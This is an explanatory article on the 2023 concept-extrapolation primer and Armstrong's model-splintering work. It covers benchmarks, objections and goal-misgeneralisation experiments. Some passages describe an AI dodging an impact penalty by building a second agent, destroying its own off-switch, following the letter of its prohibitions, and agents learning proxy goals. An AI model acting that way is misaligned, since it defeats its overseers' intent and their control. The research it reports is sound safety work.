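# "Concept Extrapolation: A Conceptual Primer" (Franklin, Gorman, Ashton and Armstrong, 2023)

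## Where the idea came from, 2020 to early 2023

*Concept Extrapolation: A Conceptual Primer* (2023) is a six-page workshop paper on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. Matija Franklin of University College London wrote it with Hal Ashton and with Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong of the Oxford company Aligned AI. It discusses what should happen to a concept that an AI system learned in one setting when the setting changes. It offers a vocabulary and an argument but no experiment. Most of the vocabulary comes from forum posts that Armstrong had been writing since 2020, and the closest thing to a test was an image benchmark that his company released in 2022, so the paper itself contains neither the mathematics nor the data.

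This section uses several terms from machine learning. *Training data* are the examples from which a program learns, such as a few thousand emails already sorted into junk and ordinary mail for a spam filter. A *classifier* is a program that assigns each item to a category, like a phone app that names a plant from a photograph. For programs that learn to act, a *reward function* scores behaviour during training. A robot vacuum cleaner, for instance, might earn a point for every gram of dust it picks up. A *proxy* is a feature or measure that correlates with the intended goal in training but is not the goal itself. Exam marks are a proxy for learning, but a pupil can also raise them by memorising last year's answers. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is later used on. Someone who learned to drive in a dry summer faces a similar change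 when driving on ice for the first time.

### The 2020 post on model splintering

Armstrong, formerly a senior researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced model splintering in a 2020 post, *Model splintering: moving from one imperfect model to another*. A "model" here is a world-model, the set of features, and the relations between them, that an AI or a person uses to describe the world. A good idea for making an AI safe, phrased in terms of one world-model, can lose its clear meaning when the person or the AI moves to another imperfect one. In one of Armstrong's examples, Homer programs an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. "Honour" has since come to cover reputation, chastity, personal integrity and vengeance, among other things, and Homer's instruction would not specify which of them to increase. Rohin Shah, summarising the post in the Alignment Newsletter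 issue *AI safety research problems in the AI-GA framework*, described splintering as a problem that seems to underlie many others in AI safety.

Armstrong complained that existing theory mostly approximated an ideal reasoner, one that starts with every possible world among its hypotheses. AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a fully general learning agent, would move from classical to quantum physics by shifting probability from some hypotheses to others. It does the same after every observation, so nothing in the algorithm would mark when a goal stated in classical terms stopped making sense. Armstrong wanted to study the step from one flawed world-model to the next, because that is when an AI ought to become cautious or ask somebody.

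The formalism starts from features, which can be anything one might state about a situation, such as the pressure in a room, the momentum of a particle or a past observation. A world-model also needs a probability distribution over the features' values, so that someone who knows some of the values can infer something about the rest. A companion post, *Model splintering formalism*, defines a model as three objects, *M* = {*F*, *E*, *Q*}, where *F* is the set of features, *E* the set of environments and *Q* the probability distribution. A prediction has the form *Q*(*E*₁ | *E*₂), the probability that a situation is of kind *E*₁ given that it is of kind *E*₂.

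Now take a second world-model, *M*\* = {*F*\*, *E*\*, *Q*\*}, with more features. A translation *q* carries situations described in the new features back to their old descriptions, usually by forgetting detail. Several new situations may share one old description, so *q*⁻¹(*E*₁) stands for all the new situations that the old model would have lumped together as *E*₁. This allows a comparison of the two distributions on the old model's own ground:

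*Q*\*₀(*E*₁ | *E*₂) = *Q*\*(*q*⁻¹(*E*₁) | *q*⁻¹(*E*₂))

The new world-model is a *refinement* of the old one if *Q*\*₀ is at least as good as *Q* by the chosen standard, such as accuracy or simplicity.

Armstrong illustrated these steps with a gas in a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. The old features are pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas, and the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, determines any one of them from the others. The new world-model consists of atoms, and its features are their positions and speeds. Translating back means taking averages, since temperature reflects the atoms' mean kinetic energy and pressure reflects their collisions with the walls. With a single kind of atom, the ideal gas law comes out as a statistical summary of the atoms' motion, so the two distributions agree and the move is a pure refinement.

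With several kinds of atom, the two distributions may not agree. The ideal gas law is then slightly wrong, by an amount that depends on the gas, and the van der Waals equation, which has different constants for each gas, is more accurate. The old features don't distinguish a litre of nitrogen from a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure, but the new ones do. The comparison therefore reveals an error in the old model as well as a gap, and Armstrong suggested measuring how far apart the two distributions are in typical environments.

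The 2020 post also considers what happens to a goal, which is the part that matters for alignment. It borrows an imaginary sorting job in which every object is either a red, smooth, dark cube or a blue, furry, glowing egg. Suppose that the reward function counts red objects. An AI that also registers shape and texture could instead count cubes, or smooth objects, or take any weighted mixture of these counts whose weights add up to one. All of them give the same score during training, and the extra features do no harm as long as red objects are still cubes. Once red eggs turn up, these counts give different scores, and the old reward function no longer determines what the AI should count.

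Armstrong saw that a candidate such as "Count the red objects, except for this particular one" can also match the training record, and that if such candidates are allowed, every reward function splinters all the time. His definition therefore considers only "natural" extensions of the old reward. What counts as natural depends on a measure of simplicity and a tolerance for error that he left open, and he conceded that the definition contained "weaselly terms". This gap is serious because most of the problem is telling sensible candidates from silly ones.

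By 2022 he had also recast the scheme in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. He told AXRP that the result was so general that it was easy to build toy worlds where a concept extends well and others where it cannot. The framework reassured him that it could accommodate even the strangest change of world-model. But he said, "whether it is useful except as a thinking tool, I don't know", and expected experiments to settle the question.

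### Aligned AI

The experiments came out of Aligned AI, a benefit corporation that Gorman and Armstrong founded. Gorman was an AI researcher living in San Francisco when she met Armstrong at a talk he gave on why an AI will misjudge what people want if it infers this only from their behaviour, as she recounts in Lev-Ram's *Meet Rebecca Gorman, whose company, Aligned AI, is trying to match up...* (2023). They did research together before starting the company, which launched in February 2022, according to EA Forum's *Aligned AI* page. Explaining why they chose a for-profit company, Gorman said she used to ask Armstrong how alignment research would get into the AIs that people were building. He would answer that DeepMind and OpenAI would build it in, and she would ask about other developers.

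The founding post by Armstrong (2022), *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, claimed that extending values correctly to new situations is necessary and almost sufficient for alignment. One reader, who had followed Armstrong's work for years, downvoted the post because it announced a promising route without saying what had changed. Armstrong replied that the problem felt central in a way that earlier approaches had not, and that it had already yielded some key concepts. These are reasons to work on the problem more than evidence that a solution is close. Another reader thought the proposal renamed coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's older idea that an AI should follow what people would want if they knew more and had more self-control. According to Armstrong, Yudkowsky's scheme idealises a person and derives values from the result, whereas his own extends features from one world-model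 to another and can begin without any knowledge of human psychology.

### HappyFaces

The company started with image classification because it looked easier than training agents and might have commercial uses. In *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, Aligned AI (2022) released HappyFaces, a collection of pictures that each show a smiling or unsmiling face with the word HAPPY or SAD written across it. In the labelled set, every smiling face says HAPPY and every unsmiling face says SAD. A classifier can therefore get all of these right by reading the word or by looking at the mouth, and an ordinary neural network may well settle on the word, which is more prominent. The labels are equally consistent with wanting an emotion detector or a text reader. If the makers wanted an emotion detector, a network that reads the word has learned a proxy and will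 misclassify a smiling face marked SAD, an error the field calls goal misgeneralisation. If they wanted a text reader, the network would be wrong to rely on the mouth.

A second, unlabelled set contains all four combinations of word and expression, and the algorithm isn't told which picture shows which combination. It has to use both sets to produce two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression. A validation set with equal numbers of the four combinations then shows how well it has separated word from expression. After that, the algorithm needs to ask a human about only one picture on which the classifiers disagree, and the answer identifies the classifier that its makers wanted. This requires fewer labels than asking about every picture that looks odd, because the one answer settles every later conflict of the same kind.

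Difficulty depends on the *mix rate*, the percentage of unlabelled pictures in which word and face conflict. At a low rate the algorithm sees few such pictures. Low rates are of most interest because unusual cases will presumably be rare at first in a deployed system. The stated ultimate aim was a method that could work with a single picture. Aligned AI set two measures. The first is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of pictures right. The second is the average performance over mix rates from 0 to 30%, measured as an area under the curve and scaled so that a perfect score is 1. Aligned AI's own method, unpublished at the time, scored 0.925 at a 10% mix rate and 0.903 on the second measure.

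These figures look better than they are, because mostly random behaviour can reach 0.75. For example, a program that reads the word and gives the same answer for both tasks would be right about every word and about half of the faces, which averages 0.75. Measured from that baseline, 0.903 is about three fifths of the way to a perfect score and 0.925 is seven tenths. The method does separate the two features, but the company created both the method and the benchmark.

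The comparison was with DivDis, from Lee, Yao and Finn's *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). Their running example is a set of photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which a program could sort by animal or by background. DivDis trains one neural network with several output "heads". Every head is trained to classify the labelled pictures correctly, while a penalty on the unlabelled ones pushes each pair of heads towards statistical independence, so that one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the most accurate head is chosen. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a bird-sorting task in which background predicted species perfectly. Its accuracy on the worst-handled combination of bird and background was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of separately trained models.

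Independence is a good target only if the real features are independent in the unlabelled data. When each feature splits the pictures evenly, that means a mix rate of 50%. At 10%, word and expression agree in nine pictures out of ten, and a penalty on dependence pulls the heads away from the two correct answers. Aligned AI noted that DivDis tends to work best at around 50%. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the company's successor method, later found over six datasets that DivDis performed best at 50% and worse on either side. An independent study, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, also found methods of this family highly sensitive to the make-up of the unlabelled data. DivDis was therefore bound to struggle on HappyFaces, which emphasised mix rates below 30%, though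 that emphasis is defensible given the benchmark's purpose.

The demand for exactly two classifiers also makes the task easier than the general problem. Armstrong explained this on the AXRP podcast using images of handwritten digits, in which a zero above another zero is labelled "zero" and a one above another one is labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could use hundreds, since any curve of either zero would be enough to identify the label. Which features are worth separating depends on which ones stop occurring together in the unlabelled data. If zeros start to appear above ones, it is useful to separate the top digit from the bottom digit, but if the left and right halves of digits are swapped, a different split is useful. Armstrong considered this an insight that the theory had gained from the practical work.

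A commenter named Koen thought that the benchmark had become a clustering problem and was no longer about distribution shift. One could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups by similarity, use the labelled set to identify the HAPPY-and-smiling and SAD-and-unsmiling groups, and assign the other two groups in the two possible ways, which yields both classifiers. Koen did not expect this simple version to win, because the sorting step ignores information in the labels, but more specialised clustering algorithms can use it. Somebody planning a hackathon then asked how to stop contestants from cropping each picture and training one classifier on the face and the other on the text. The suggested answer was to ask them not to. Koen agreed that cropping would be cheating on a benchmark, but said that a customer buying an alignment product would want it to contain as much knowledge of the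 problem as possible.

Aligned AI accepted the point about customers and said that companies should employ engineers who know the product. It intended HappyFaces as a toy model for automatically detecting and correcting unexpected splintering in systems already in use, which would help those engineers. Koen called that a good way to frame it. The reply answers the cropping objection, since nobody can crop out a feature they have not thought of. It does less to answer the clustering objection, because a monitoring tool could run a clustering algorithm too. The recipe of four groups and two classifiers works only when someone already knows how many features will stop occurring together, but the benchmark is built on the same assumption. The hackathon plan seems to have gone ahead in some form, as a hackathon on "robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity" was announced on 31 January 2023.

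## The paper's definitions and its central argument

The first international workshop on Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems, held in London on 30 May 2023, accepted the primer, and Franklin et al. posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 19 June. Koohy (2023), in *C-MAS Workshop*, describes the workshop's subject as systems of people and AI that treat citizens, with their diverse needs and preferences, as the primary agents. More than 50 academics took part. None of the primer's ten references is to Armstrong's forum posts, so participants could not have learned from the paper where to find the 2020 formalism or readers' objections to it.

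### The four definitions

The primer defines concept extrapolation as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal from one context and extend it safely to a more general one. *Concept extrapolation key posts*, the index to a sequence of forum posts, has almost the same sentence, but with "a narrow training situation" in place of "one context". The primer's wording is broader because it also covers a court applying an old statute to a new technology.

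The definition belongs to a set of four. Two of the terms name a kind of damage and two name its repair:

- *Model splintering* is the breakdown of a concept when the correlated features that defined it come apart.
- *Value splintering* is model splintering that makes a reward function, goal or preference invalid.
- *Concept extrapolation* extends a concept to a new setting after it has splintered, keeping as much of its meaning as possible.
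- *Value extrapolation* is concept extrapolation where the concept is a value, goal, preference or reward function.

Armstrong and Gorman first separated these terms in a forum post in early 2022, where they said they had previously lumped them together. One of the post's examples is attainable utility preservation, a safety method that penalises an AI for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. In ordinary situations, this ability is a fair measure of the AI's power, so the penalty keeps the AI from gaining too much of it. Armstrong had earlier described a case in which the AI gets round the penalty by building a second agent. The formula still gives a value in that case, but the value no longer measures power. The concept of power has splintered, and repairing it is concept extrapolation.

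Value extrapolation is the stricter task, because scientists can drop a concept that is no longer useful. Physicists refined "heat" and biologists abandoned "vitalism", but an AI instructed to prevent suffering can't abandon "suffering", as Armstrong argued in the second part of *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026). It has to find something in its new description of the world that can fill the same role.

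In the 2022 post, a concept breaks when someone moves from one world-model to another. The primer uses this account too, but also describes concepts as shifting when the world changes over time. Physicists had to rework "energy" and "inertial mass" when relativity replaced Newtonian mechanics, an example of the first kind, since the world had stayed the same. An example of the second is that surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it, which changed the world, while anyone who still judged death by the pulse was using an unchanged world-model.

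This difference matters for safety. An AI that adopts a new world-model has an obvious occasion to check whether its goals still make sense, but if its surroundings change and its world-model doesn't, it will go on applying the old definition, possibly with full confidence. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, the first part of his 2026 argument, Armstrong covers both cases by starting from the moment when the old model stops being a good model of reality, whatever the reason. He also accepts that an agent never observes a splintering directly and has to infer it from odd observations. The AI therefore has to detect a splintering before it can extrapolate, and none of the four definitions includes a method for doing so.

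They also don't require a single correct result. Armstrong told AXRP that splintering runs along a continuum from trivial cases, such as whether a car in a new colour is still a car, to complete changes in how someone describes reality. Some concepts have one clear successor, but "temperature" has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. The ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successor in modern physics, although the prediction that a stone thrown into a pond will sink still holds.

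### Death and the transplant surgeon

The primer illustrates all this with death. Before modern surgery, a stopped heart went with nearly everything else that people meant by the word. The blood stopped circulating, breathing ceased, the brain failed within minutes and the person never woke up. A definition that mentioned only the heart would have given the right answer almost every time. Heart transplants separated these features, and did so differently for the two patients involved:

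| Feature | A dead person before modern surgery | Recipient during the operation | Brain-dead donor before the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | No | No | Yes |
| Circulation | No | Yes, by machine | Yes |
| Oxygen supply | No | Yes, by machine | Yes, by ventilator |
| Working brain | No | Yes, under anaesthetic | No |
| Prospect of waking | No | Yes | No |

Suppose an AI whose job is to catch killers has learned from older cases that a person whose heart has stopped is dead. It would arrest transplant surgeons, because they deliberately stop hearts. Its observations would be correct, but the concept of death has splintered, and so has the goal of catching killers. Defining death by the state of the brain would extrapolate the concept, and an AI that left the surgeons alone and still caught poisoners would have extrapolated the value.

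The donor is a harder case than the recipient, who wakes up after the operation and so clearly was not killed. By the old definition the donor is alive until a surgeon removes the heart, which would make the removal a killing. After Juro Wada performed Japan's first heart transplant in 1968, he faced a murder complaint over the donor, which prosecutors later dropped. In the same year a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. In 1981 a US presidential commission endorsed a model statute under which a person is dead after irreversibly losing either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. British doctors test for the loss of brainstem function instead.

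Experts still don't fully agree. Some patients who meet the usual clinical tests for brain death retain activity in the hypothalamus, which regulates hormones, so it is debatable whether they have lost "all functions". The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for US states, tried to revise the text but suspended the attempt in 2023 because its members could not reach a consensus.

The history supports the primer's claim that concepts splinter, but it makes repairing them look less like a technical task. An AI that encountered the first heart transplant in 1967 could have worked out that the recipient was alive, but not the accepted status of the donor, because people had not yet chosen one. The aim of "keeping as much of its meaning as possible" does not settle the choice either, since the heartbeat, the whole brain, the brainstem and the capacity for consciousness were each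 part of what the word had meant.

### The argument for necessity

The primer's main claim is that an AI cannot be aligned without this ability. The argument has three premises:

1. Human concepts, including those in which people state their goals, are bundles of features that usually occur together.
2. Training data come mostly from settings where the features do occur together, so the data cannot settle every case in which they separate.
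3. Deployment brings such cases.

It follows that a deployed AI will sometimes face a situation in which its training is compatible with several readings of its goal, some of them bad. The death example fits each step. The premises are plausible, and Armstrong later gave a reason to think the third is stronger than it looks. He argues in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* that an AI that optimises hard will look for easy ways to score well in the unusual cases its goal covers, where the score is most likely to differ from the intended result. Such an AI would help to produce these unusual cases.

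To conclude from this that "an aligned AI must be capable of concept extrapolation", one also has to assume that the AI has no acceptable way to avoid the decision. It might stop, work only in a narrow domain, or ask someone. Rohin Shah argued for the last option in 2021, when Armstrong presented an earlier version of the argument. A good personal assistant who doesn't know which of two options an employer would prefer explains the consequences and asks. Shah accepted that this takes some knowledge of human values, but not enough to resolve every exotic philosophical case in advance.

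Armstrong answered in 2026 that asking well depends on concepts that also splinter. People would want the AI to obtain the uncoerced opinion of a reliably informed person. A list of the future positions of atoms would be accurate but useless, so the AI has to summarise and judge which details are important, such as whether to mention the suffering of insects. "Uncoerced" is just as hard to apply. If a child is in danger and there is no time to explain, most parents would want the AI to pressure them, but not if it had arranged the danger.

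He makes a similar case about narrow systems, including several he had helped devise. One design makes an AI indifferent to whether people switch it off. The AI then has no reason to stop them, but it also has no reason to preserve the switch, and might melt it down to make a coin. An AI designed to preserve the purpose of the switch would have to extend that purpose to situations its designers never described. Even an instruction to have little impact relies on human priorities, because if impact were measured by the mass moved, killing everyone on Earth would count for much less than slightly changing the planets' orbits.

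These replies show that an AI which acts widely in the world has to extrapolate some concepts, such as "informed" and "uncoerced". They don't show that it must extrapolate human values as a whole, and *Value generalisation Theory of Change* concedes that some other method, combined with a partial ability to extrapolate, might in theory be enough. Armstrong adds that such a combination, if it worked, would count as a solution to the full problem. That makes the necessity claim harder to refute but somewhat less informative, since any method that worked would confirm it.

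The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes a weaker requirement in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He argues that an AI's motives need not resemble human ones, as long as they produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs that the AI actually meets. An AI with a rather alien idea of death could meet this requirement if, in every case it encountered, it refused to take power from people. Carlsmith grants that his reply doesn't answer some standard worries, including that an AI might obey the letter of its prohibitions and find the nearest plan they don't forbid. That would be a case of splintering, because the forbidden category would no longer match the purpose of the prohibition. His proposal still reduces the task from extending human concepts in general to making a few restraints hold where failure would be catastrophic.

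### What the paper asserts or leaves unmeasured

The primer's definition requires an AI to extend a concept "safely", but the paper gives no measure of safety or of how much meaning an extension preserves. Two engineers could therefore disagree about whether a system had extrapolated or merely guessed, and the definition would not help them decide. This problem did not arise with HappyFaces because its makers had fixed the right answers in advance, but nobody had such answers for how to extend the concept of death in 1967.

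Armstrong acknowledged this difficulty when he spoke to AXRP. He said that people want their concepts to extrapolate well, but that what counts as extrapolating well "itself is a judgment based on our values", which must also be extrapolated. This circularity may be unavoidable, but a practical substitute is to compare the AI with people. When a reader asked in 2026 how to verify that an AI's moral goals had been met, the reply under *Value generalisation 2* was that a good theory of generalisation would allow developers to test, and to some extent prove, that an AI generalises human values at least as well as any human would. This gives a standard in principle, but researchers have yet to produce the theory it depends on.

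Necessity is also a weaker result than sufficiency, which Armstrong's founding post for Aligned AI had almost claimed. An AI could work out which values people would want it to have and follow different ones, just as a fraudster may understand honesty very well. *Value generalisation 2* uses this possibility to argue against relying on larger models and more data, since such models might acquire the ability to extend values without that ability being central to their goals. Armstrong would therefore build an explicit mechanism for extending values into the goals from the start. The primer's argument establishes only that an AI needs to get the ability from somewhere, not that this is the only way to provide it.

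Two other claims in the primer are asserted without argument. One is that continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after its release, is essential. This is reasonable if the world keeps changing, but a system with fixed parameters can still use new information provided with a task, or recognise that a case is unfamiliar and hand it over. Continual learning also makes it possible for the system's values to drift, so it could cause the failure it was meant to prevent.

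The other assertion is that only mathematical concepts never splinter. But informal mathematical concepts have splintered. With finite collections, taking something away always leaves a smaller collection, and two collections are the same size exactly when their members pair off one to one. With infinite collections, these two tests can conflict. The even numbers leave out half of the whole numbers, but each whole number *n* pairs with the even number 2*n*. Mathematicians extended "same size" to infinite collections by keeping the pairing test and giving up the other. The primer's claim is safer if it covers only concepts with a complete formal definition, which stay fixed because nobody may reinterpret them. Even then, applying these concepts to the world is less secure. Armstrong later wrote that formal alignment schemes stay rigorous only while their assumptions continue to match the world.

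### Filan's objection

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a more general difficulty. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer almost every day, so the world is almost always in a state that no training data contain. Any concept could then be extrapolated to continue as usual after the next block or to reverse. Suppose Filan wants a high bank balance. He might always want it high, or he might want it high until the blockchain reaches a certain length and low from then on. Both extrapolations fit everything he has done so far.

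This is a version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a made-up colour. A thing is grue if it is green and was examined before some date, or if it is blue and was not. Every emerald examined so far supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly and that the set of possible extrapolations is huge and growing. But he denied that the set of acceptable extrapolations grows in the same way, and he offered several ways to find acceptable ones.

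One approach was to hedge between the candidate reward functions. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are two candidates with positive values, an AI can maximise log *R*₁ + log *R*₂. A logarithm rises more and more slowly as its argument grows, and falls without limit as its argument approaches zero, so the AI has a strong reason not to sacrifice either goal completely. This works for goals that can coexist. For example, an AI unsure whether to pursue human flourishing or paperclips could provide plenty of both. But, as Filan pointed out, there is no such compromise between a high balance and a low one. Armstrong accepted that the method does not really work for strictly opposed values and called it a placeholder.

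He then suggested that strange extrapolations would tend to cancel out, because for every candidate in which a value suddenly reverses, there is another in which it suddenly doubles. But these two don't fully cancel. If the usual value counts as 1, its reversal as −1 and its doubling as 2, the two odd candidates average 0.5, which keeps the value's direction but halves its strength. Even this result depends on giving the two equal weight. Filan asked where such weights would come from, since somebody who gave equal weight to the ordinary value and its reversal would be indifferent to everything.

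Armstrong compared this to the problem of induction in science, where people also need a prior, a judgment of how plausible each hypothesis is before the evidence comes in. He would base the prior partly on simplicity, though he did not want to rely on it too much, and partly on the fact that human values rarely reverse for no reason. People also have preferences about their own preferences. Most would say no if asked whether they would like their values to flip when the blockchain reaches some length. As a last resort, a programmer could add a rule against unexplained reversals and test whether it helped.

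This is a fair answer to the blockchain case, because almost everyone agrees that the length of the blockchain is irrelevant. Filan's other example was a world in which somebody had switched off everyone's consciousness, a new feature that is extremely important. Armstrong admitted that people were using human judgment to tell these cases apart. This makes the comparison with science awkward, because a physicist can correct a bad prior when its predictions fail, but for values, according to *Value generalisation 2*, "there is no ground truth". An AI with a bad prior about what matters might therefore never get the equivalent of a failed prediction. People could object to what it did, but the AI would still have to decide how much weight to give their objections. The primer's definition has the same problem, since what counts as preserving meaning depends on which new features an AI should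 ignore.

### A true reward function?

The primer refers to a "true underlying reward function", as if the right extrapolation already existed and the AI only had to find it. Less than a year earlier, Armstrong had said on the AXRP podcast that there is no "true essence of human value" for alignment to reach. In his view, people have pieces of values, formed in real and imagined situations, that contradict one another when anyone tries to formalise them. He concluded only that, in theory, alignment would have to be possible if a true essence existed, and that without one neither success nor failure is guaranteed.

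The two positions are compatible for small tasks. The makers of an emotion detector know they want it to look at faces, so "true reward function" is a harmless name for what they had in mind. But the phrase is misleading for a concept such as equality. Armstrong's own example was the path from the American declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He thought one could trace a fairly straight line between them, even though votes for women contradicted what the declaration's signatories intended. That line is easy to see in hindsight, but in 1776 the principle could have been extended in other ways, and people who did so could also have claimed to be faithful to the original.

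If how to extend a concept to new situations is partly a choice, then who makes that choice is a question for policy as well as engineering. "Concept Extrapolation" makes two policy recommendations but sets no threshold for either, so a regulator who wanted to enforce them would have to set the thresholds. For a concept like death, officials would first have to agree on what counts as a right answer.

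## The paper's examples and its link to generalisation and safety

Most of the primer's other examples come from machine learning and, unlike the example of death, have agreed right answers. People agree on which animals are wolves and which are foxes, and the player in a coin-collecting game is supposed to collect the coin. The programs in these examples fail because they learned something else that gave the same answers in training.

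### Splintering as out-of-distribution behaviour

Franklin and colleagues describe model splintering as a variation of "out-of-distribution" behaviour, the trouble programs have after a distribution shift. They add that such shifts make all machine learning models degrade in deployment. This claim is too strong, because a concept splinters only when a shift separates its features, and many shifts don't. If a spam filter starts to receive twice as much mail at weekends, the distribution has changed, but junk mail looks the same as before.

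A program can also fail on new data without having learned the wrong concept. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it competently and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its own past rewards. Only the second failure is a splintering, because "follow the other player" and "visit the spheres in the right order" had led to the same route in training but led to different routes with the new bot.

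Which feature a program learns depends on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. The primer compares this to Occam's razor and describes the classifier as settling on the simplest difference it can find. But simplicity doesn't fully explain which feature a program learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although colour isn't obviously simpler than shape. In another of their games, only opening chests earned a reward, but the agent went out of its way to collect more keys than it could use. One likely reason is that it picked up keys more often than it opened chests, which made collecting keys easier to learn.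 "Simplest" in the primer is therefore best read as "easiest for this network to learn", and researchers often find out which feature that is only after training.

### The question about underspecification

A reader of the 2022 forum post that separated the four terms asked how splintering differs from *underspecification*, and whether the alignment setting was the only difference. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, had given the older term a precise meaning. Let *f* be a predictor, let *P* be the distribution of the training data, and let the loss ℓ measure how wrong a prediction is. The predictor's risk is its average loss:

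*R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)], with (*X*, *Y*) drawn from *P*

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors whose risk is about equally low. Since risk is the only criterion, the choice among them is arbitrary. D'Amour and colleagues showed this by changing details as trivial as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting values. The resulting networks did equally well on ordinary test data but differed on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. They found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

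The primer doesn't cite this work, but part of its definition comes close to it, describing value splintering as leading to "multiple ways of expressing rewards on labeled data". Its account still allows a distinction between underspecification and splintering. Underspecification is a property of the training procedure and its data, and it does no harm while the candidate predictors agree. Splintering is the separation of features that makes them disagree. The labelled pictures in HappyFaces underspecified the task from the start, but this caused no problem until a smiling face appeared with SAD written across it.

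Splintering can also happen without underspecification. "Dead means that the heart has stopped" was a specific rule, but advances in surgery made it wrong. Underspecification also doesn't cover cases like the first transplant donor, where people had not yet settled which answer they wanted. For an ordinary classifier, though, much of what the primer describes was already known as underspecification, with better evidence behind it.

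### Wolves, X-rays and coins

The wolf and fox example is hypothetical. A classifier trained on pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass might learn to tell white from green, and it would then fail on a wolf in a meadow. Shah and colleagues describe a similar real experiment, in which an earlier team trained a classifier on wolves and huskies. The team deliberately chose wolf pictures that all had snow in them, and the classifier learned to detect snow. This shows that a network can learn a shortcut that someone has put in its training data, but not how often ordinary data contain one.

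The pneumothorax example is an unplanned failure that researchers measured in a trained neural network. A pneumothorax is a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space around the lung, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The team then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and found that 80% had one.

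They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect program gets 1. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The program therefore did worst on untreated patients, whose lives might depend on the diagnosis, and the overall figure doesn't show this weakness. The primer overstates the result when it calls the program a chest drain detector and its classification useless. An AUC of 0.77 is well above guessing, so the program had learned something besides drains.

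This case doesn't fit the primer's explanation as well as the wolf example does. For the imagined classifier, animal and background predict the label equally well, and inductive bias determines which one it uses. In hospital records, a drain can be better evidence than the lung itself, because it shows that a doctor has already made the diagnosis, perhaps using information that isn't in the image. A program that ignored drains could well score worse on such records. D'Amour and colleagues therefore class medical examples of this kind as structural failures rather than underspecification. In a structural failure, the training data reward the wrong rule, so more X-rays from the same hospitals wouldn't help.

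Later work confirmed the shortcut and linked it to a difference in performance between male and female patients. In another X-ray collection, *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that this difference was significant when drains were distributed as they naturally occur, but not after the data were balanced by drain. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) still uses the problem as a test case, evaluating a remedy on training sets in which three quarters of the pneumothorax cases have a drain.

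Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the hidden groups automatically. They clustered the pneumothorax images by similarity, using the network's internal features, and compared the groups with the highest and lowest error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the same method failed to isolate the groups they were looking for. Clustering can therefore expose a splintered concept, as the HappyFaces commenter expected, but not reliably.

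Researchers have also run experiments on CoinRun, the last of the three examples. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a simple platform game. The player starts at the far left, the coin lies at the far right, and only the coin earns a reward. A computer generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others. Cobbe and colleagues studied how many levels an agent must train on before it can handle new ones, and found that agents overfitted noticeably even with 16,000. The coin was always at the far right, so their tests could not show whether an agent had learned to get the coin or just to run right.

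Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the end of the level, then put it in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles and reached the end, but they generally ignored the coin. In a further test, the researchers let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. It carried on to the right in all 114 trials where it reached the wall, although the part of the network that estimates future reward gave the highest value to standing next to the wall. One training run had produced two different proxies for getting the coin, "go right" and "be at the wall".

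They then placed the coin at a random position in 2% of the training levels, and the agents pursued it far more reliably. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level, after which agents could find it anywhere.

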